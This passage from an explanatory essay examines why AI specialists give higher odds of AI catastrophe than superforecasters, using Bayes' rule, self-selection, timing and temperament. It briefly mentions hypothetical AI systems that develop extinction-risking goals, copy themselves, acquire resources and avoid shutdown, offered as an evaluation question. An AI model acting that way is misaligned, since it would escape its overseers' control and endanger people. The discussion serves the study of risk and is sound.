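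The tournament itself provides stronger evidence against the knowledge explanation, because four months of argument barely moved the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues remarked that this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners weighing evidence methodically. Specialists may have a feel for AI that they can't put into words, as a mechanic may for an engine, but a reader who gives their judgments more weight for this reason has to take it on trust.

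Participants who gave high odds for threats from AI also tended to give high odds for biological and nuclear threats, Karger told 80,000 Hours. Knowing how to train an AI system wouldn't obviously make someone expect a nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is. But Karger pointed out that someone might reasonably expect AI to make the other dangers worse.

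### Speaking against one's interest

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". People usually find a warning more convincing when it could harm the person who gives it. A pipeline company's warning that its own pipeline may burst deserves more attention than the same warning from a rival.

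Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, makes this precise. In terms of odds, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{high}\mid\text{warning})}{P(\text{low}\mid\text{warning})}=\frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{low})}\times\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{high})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{low})}$$

where "high" and "low" refer to the true level of risk. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often people would give the warning if the risk were high than if it were low.

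A warning from industry specialists can count for more than one from campaigners because the specialists would seldom give it if the risk were low. In an invented example, a reader starts with a 10% probability that the risk is high, or odds of 1 to 9. Industry specialists would report high risk with probability 0.30 if it were high and 0.05 if it were low, so their report multiplies the odds by 6, giving 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. Campaigners would report high risk with probability 0.60 if it were high and 0.30 if it were low, so their report only doubles the odds, giving 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18%.

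The reverse is true of silence, which is more reassuring from the campaigners because they usually sound the alarm and the industry specialists usually don't. The odds fall by 43% if the campaigners say nothing, but by about a quarter if the specialists say nothing (0.70/0.95 is 0.74).

The weakness in this argument is the assumption that warnings are costly. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to threaten humanity is also telling investors how powerful the product is. It may hope for regulation that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Researchers who warn of catastrophe can attract grants and attention. Suppose such rewards add 0.10 to the probability that industry specialists warn, whatever the true risk. The likelihood ratio drops from 6 to

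$$\frac{0.40}{0.15}\approx 2.7$$

and the reader's probability rises only to about 23%. If the rewards were so large that specialists would warn equally often in either case, the ratio would be 1 and the warning would carry no information.

Several warnings may also be little more evidence than one. Three independent warnings that each multiplied the odds by 6 would together multiply them by 216, but the combined effect is smaller when three company heads have read the same arguments and signed the same sentence.

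A more basic problem is that most of the specialists with high estimates weren't obviously speaking against their interest. In Field's survey, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. People in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Industry was the most dismissive group, as it was among toxicologists, but its average seems to come from about 14 people, and the difference between industry and academics could easily be chance. The safety researchers' average was clearly lower, even in such a small sample, and their careers depend on other people taking the risk seriously.

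A reader who commented on one of the Forecasting Research Institute's summaries made the same point about motives. If people who work on AI safety are right, they are among the most important people in history. Superforecasters have little to lose by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. The safety researchers' alarm therefore lacks the added credibility of a statement made against the speaker's own interest, though this doesn't show that they are wrong.

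People risk nothing by forecasting anonymously, so the argument from interest applies best to what a few company leaders have said publicly under their own names, and hardly at all to the medians from surveys and tournaments.

### Who becomes a specialist and who answers

Soares's audience shows how strong self-selection can be. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. Among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, the median was 5%. Two other differences may explain part of this tenfold gap: the Harvard respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced considerably since the 2023 survey. But most of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such a talk.

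The tournament's specialists had also chosen to take part. Karger told 80,000 Hours that about 500 people applied and the organisers selected those with the most expertise. The earlier figures on effective altruism meetups (42% of specialists had attended one, compared with 9% of superforecasters) cover specialists in every field, not just AI. Of the specialists, 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on threats to human survival, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

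A difference of this size could in principle produce the whole gap. Take the extreme case in which everyone who had attended a meetup gave higher odds than everyone who hadn't, and the two groups were otherwise alike. Because 58% of the specialists had not attended, their median would fall at this point among the non-attenders' estimates, counting from the lowest:

$$\frac{50}{58}\approx 86\%$$

For the superforecasters, 91% of whom had not attended, the median would fall at 50/91, or about the 55th percentile of non-attenders. When estimates range from one in a million to one in four, the 86th percentile can easily be eight times the 55th. The estimates of real attenders and non-attenders must have overlapped, so the true effect was smaller. Still, the calculation shows that a minority with unusual views can shift a median a lot.

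The best evidence against this explanation is the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). It covered 2,778 researchers chosen for having published on AI, not for any interest in catastrophe. According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 of them answered the question about extinction or disempowerment, and their mean estimate was 16.2% and their median 5%. That median is slightly higher than the 3% from the tournament's AI specialists. The survey question was broader, since it included disempowerment and set no date, and worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. Even so, the tournament's recruitment can hardly be the only reason its specialists were concerned.

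People who choose to work in AI are probably less worried about its risks to begin with, which lowers specialists' estimates of risk overall, as may have happened among nuclear engineers. But AI safety research attracts people who are already alarmed. Both groups count as "AI specialists", so the average estimate depends heavily on how many of each a researcher recruits.

Superforecasters were selected too. They earned the title on short-run questions, where expecting little change is often a good strategy. If they carry that habit over to questions about 2100, it would lower their estimates of the chance of catastrophe for reasons unrelated to AI.

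A belief can still be true even if it influenced who became an expert. Someone who finds good evidence that a dam is unsafe may well become a dam inspector, and a survey of inspectors would then overrepresent people who worry about dams. This selection makes the inspectors' agreement with one another weaker evidence than it looks.

### A hazard with no record

Last year's deaths from lightning are a starting point for estimating next year's, but no such figure exists for extinction caused by AI. Generalists who rely on past frequencies therefore tend to start from the fact that it has never happened, while specialists ask how it might happen and how likely each step is. If this explains the gap, the two groups should be closest on events with some precedent and furthest apart on events with none.

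The tournament's overall results fit this prediction fairly well. Specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, about twice the superforecasters' 9%. Such catastrophes have precedents in wars and epidemics that killed large shares of a population. Human extinction has no precedent, and the specialists' estimate for it was six times the superforecasters'.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute examined the disagreement more closely in an "adversarial collaboration", a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement recommended the worried participants. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project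 and the typical worried participant spent 31.

At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so these numbers don't measure how far apart specialists and superforecasters usually are. The project is useful for the reasons participants gave for their views.

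Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (the worried group put the probability at 88% and the sceptics at 90%). They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

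Moderate disagreements on four such points can add up to an enormous one. Suppose a catastrophe requires all four to go badly, and that someone gives each the same probability $p$, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of catastrophe is $p^4$. The two groups' final answers correspond to

$$0.67^4\approx 20\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.186^4\approx 0.12\%$$

One person thinks each step is more likely than not, and the other gives each step about a one-in-five chance. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of 170, although neither holds an outlandish view on any single step.

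The answer also depends on which outcome a person takes as the default. One reader of the institute's summary noted that the worried group began its account by claiming that survival "requires many things to go right". Someone who thinks survival depends on all four safeguards holding, each with a 95% chance, will put the chance of catastrophe at $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%, even though each safeguard will probably hold.

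The groups' starting points differed in a similar way. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected AI to wipe out people in the same way. The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting. Another reader suggested that this preference might follow from their position, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain it. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong anyway.

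Much of the dispute turned out to be about timing. Asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, including a huge fall in population or well-being, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the whole period, the share falling before 2100 would be

$$1-0.7^{77/1000}\approx 2.7\%$$

This is more than 20 times their 0.12%. Some of the difference arises because the longer-range question included milder outcomes, but the sceptics also expected the danger to come later. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

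Evidence that arrives by 2030 will probably not settle the matter. The institute looked for short-term questions whose answers would narrow the gap between the groups. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI capable of copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, but participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics thought there was roughly a 1% chance of such a finding, but said it would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. They were evidently willing to learn from a demonstration, though argument alone had not changed their minds.

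The institute found that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for their failure to agree. Disagreement also persists on subjects other than AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

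Reasoning from mechanisms explains why specialists and generalists differ, but not why the specialists' odds are higher. Nuclear engineers also reasoned from mechanisms about disasters that had never happened, and they put the odds at one in 100 million. A disaster would require several layers of equipment to fail, so they could multiply the small probabilities of each failure. AI specialists have no agreed set of safeguards to put into such a calculation. Biologists who warned about mirror life were in a similar position, since they could describe how the bacteria might spread but not what would stop the spread.

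### Sex, race and temperament

The field is mostly male (74% in Pew's survey), so the white male effect would suggest low risk estimates. This makes it more surprising that the specialists give higher odds of catastrophe.

Suppose men put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% on average and women at 4%, whatever their expertise. A group that is 74% male would then average about 2.5%, and a group that is half male would average 3%. Even an all-male group of superforecasters would average 2%, only a fifth below the specialists' 2.5%. The difference between the sexes could produce an eightfold gap only if it were far larger and the superforecasters were the more male group. Field collected no personal information, so this explanation cannot be tested directly with that survey.

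Kahan and colleagues' theory of identity-protective cognition could explain a reversed gap. In a community that admires people for taking AI risk seriously, members who want to protect their standing would be slow to accept reassurance. Superforecasters, who earn respect by avoiding dramatic predictions, might be equally slow to accept a warning.

In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. This result fits this account, but it could reflect something other than loyalty. When people revise their views, those who trust their judgment may reasonably infer that they have seen new evidence. No source has yet separated these two explanations.

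The groups may also have differed in temperament. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, so the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that they might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers of its report guessed that the worried participants were more open to new experiences. With 11 people on each side, these are only ideas for future research.

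### Comparing AI with chemicals and nuclear power

Much of the older disagreement was about what "risk" meant. The forecasting studies removed most of that ambiguity by defining the outcome, so specialists and superforecasters cannot have disagreed merely because one group counted deaths and the other cared about dread or fairness. In the adversarial collaboration, many sceptics considered their own low odds worryingly high, so the two sides seem to have shared many values and disagreed about how likely the outcome was.

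Public debates about AI follow a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments about extinction, jobs and human relationships that leading optimists and pessimists had made on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, and much less about morality. The analysis covered only what the speakers said in public, and their private reasons may have been different.

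Specialists' employers matter for AI too, but dividing them into industry, universities and government is not enough. Safety organisations need a separate category, because their staff have as clear a stake in judging AI dangerous as company staff have in judging it safe. Surveys of toxicologists rarely faced this problem, because few respondents worked for groups that campaign against chemicals.

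Findings on experts' accuracy are harder to apply to AI. Toxicologists extrapolate from rats to people, while AI specialists have to extrapolate from the systems they can test to far more capable ones that nobody has built. They may do this better than superforecasters, but they have had no chance to check.

The group that specialists are compared with has also changed, from lay groups in the 1970s to superforecasters, who are chosen for their skill at forecasting. Superforecasters gave lower odds than specialists for nuclear war as well as for AI, so the reversal may have more to do with superforecasters than with AI. Asking reactor engineers, superforecasters and the public for the probability of the same reactor accident would help show whether AI is an exception.
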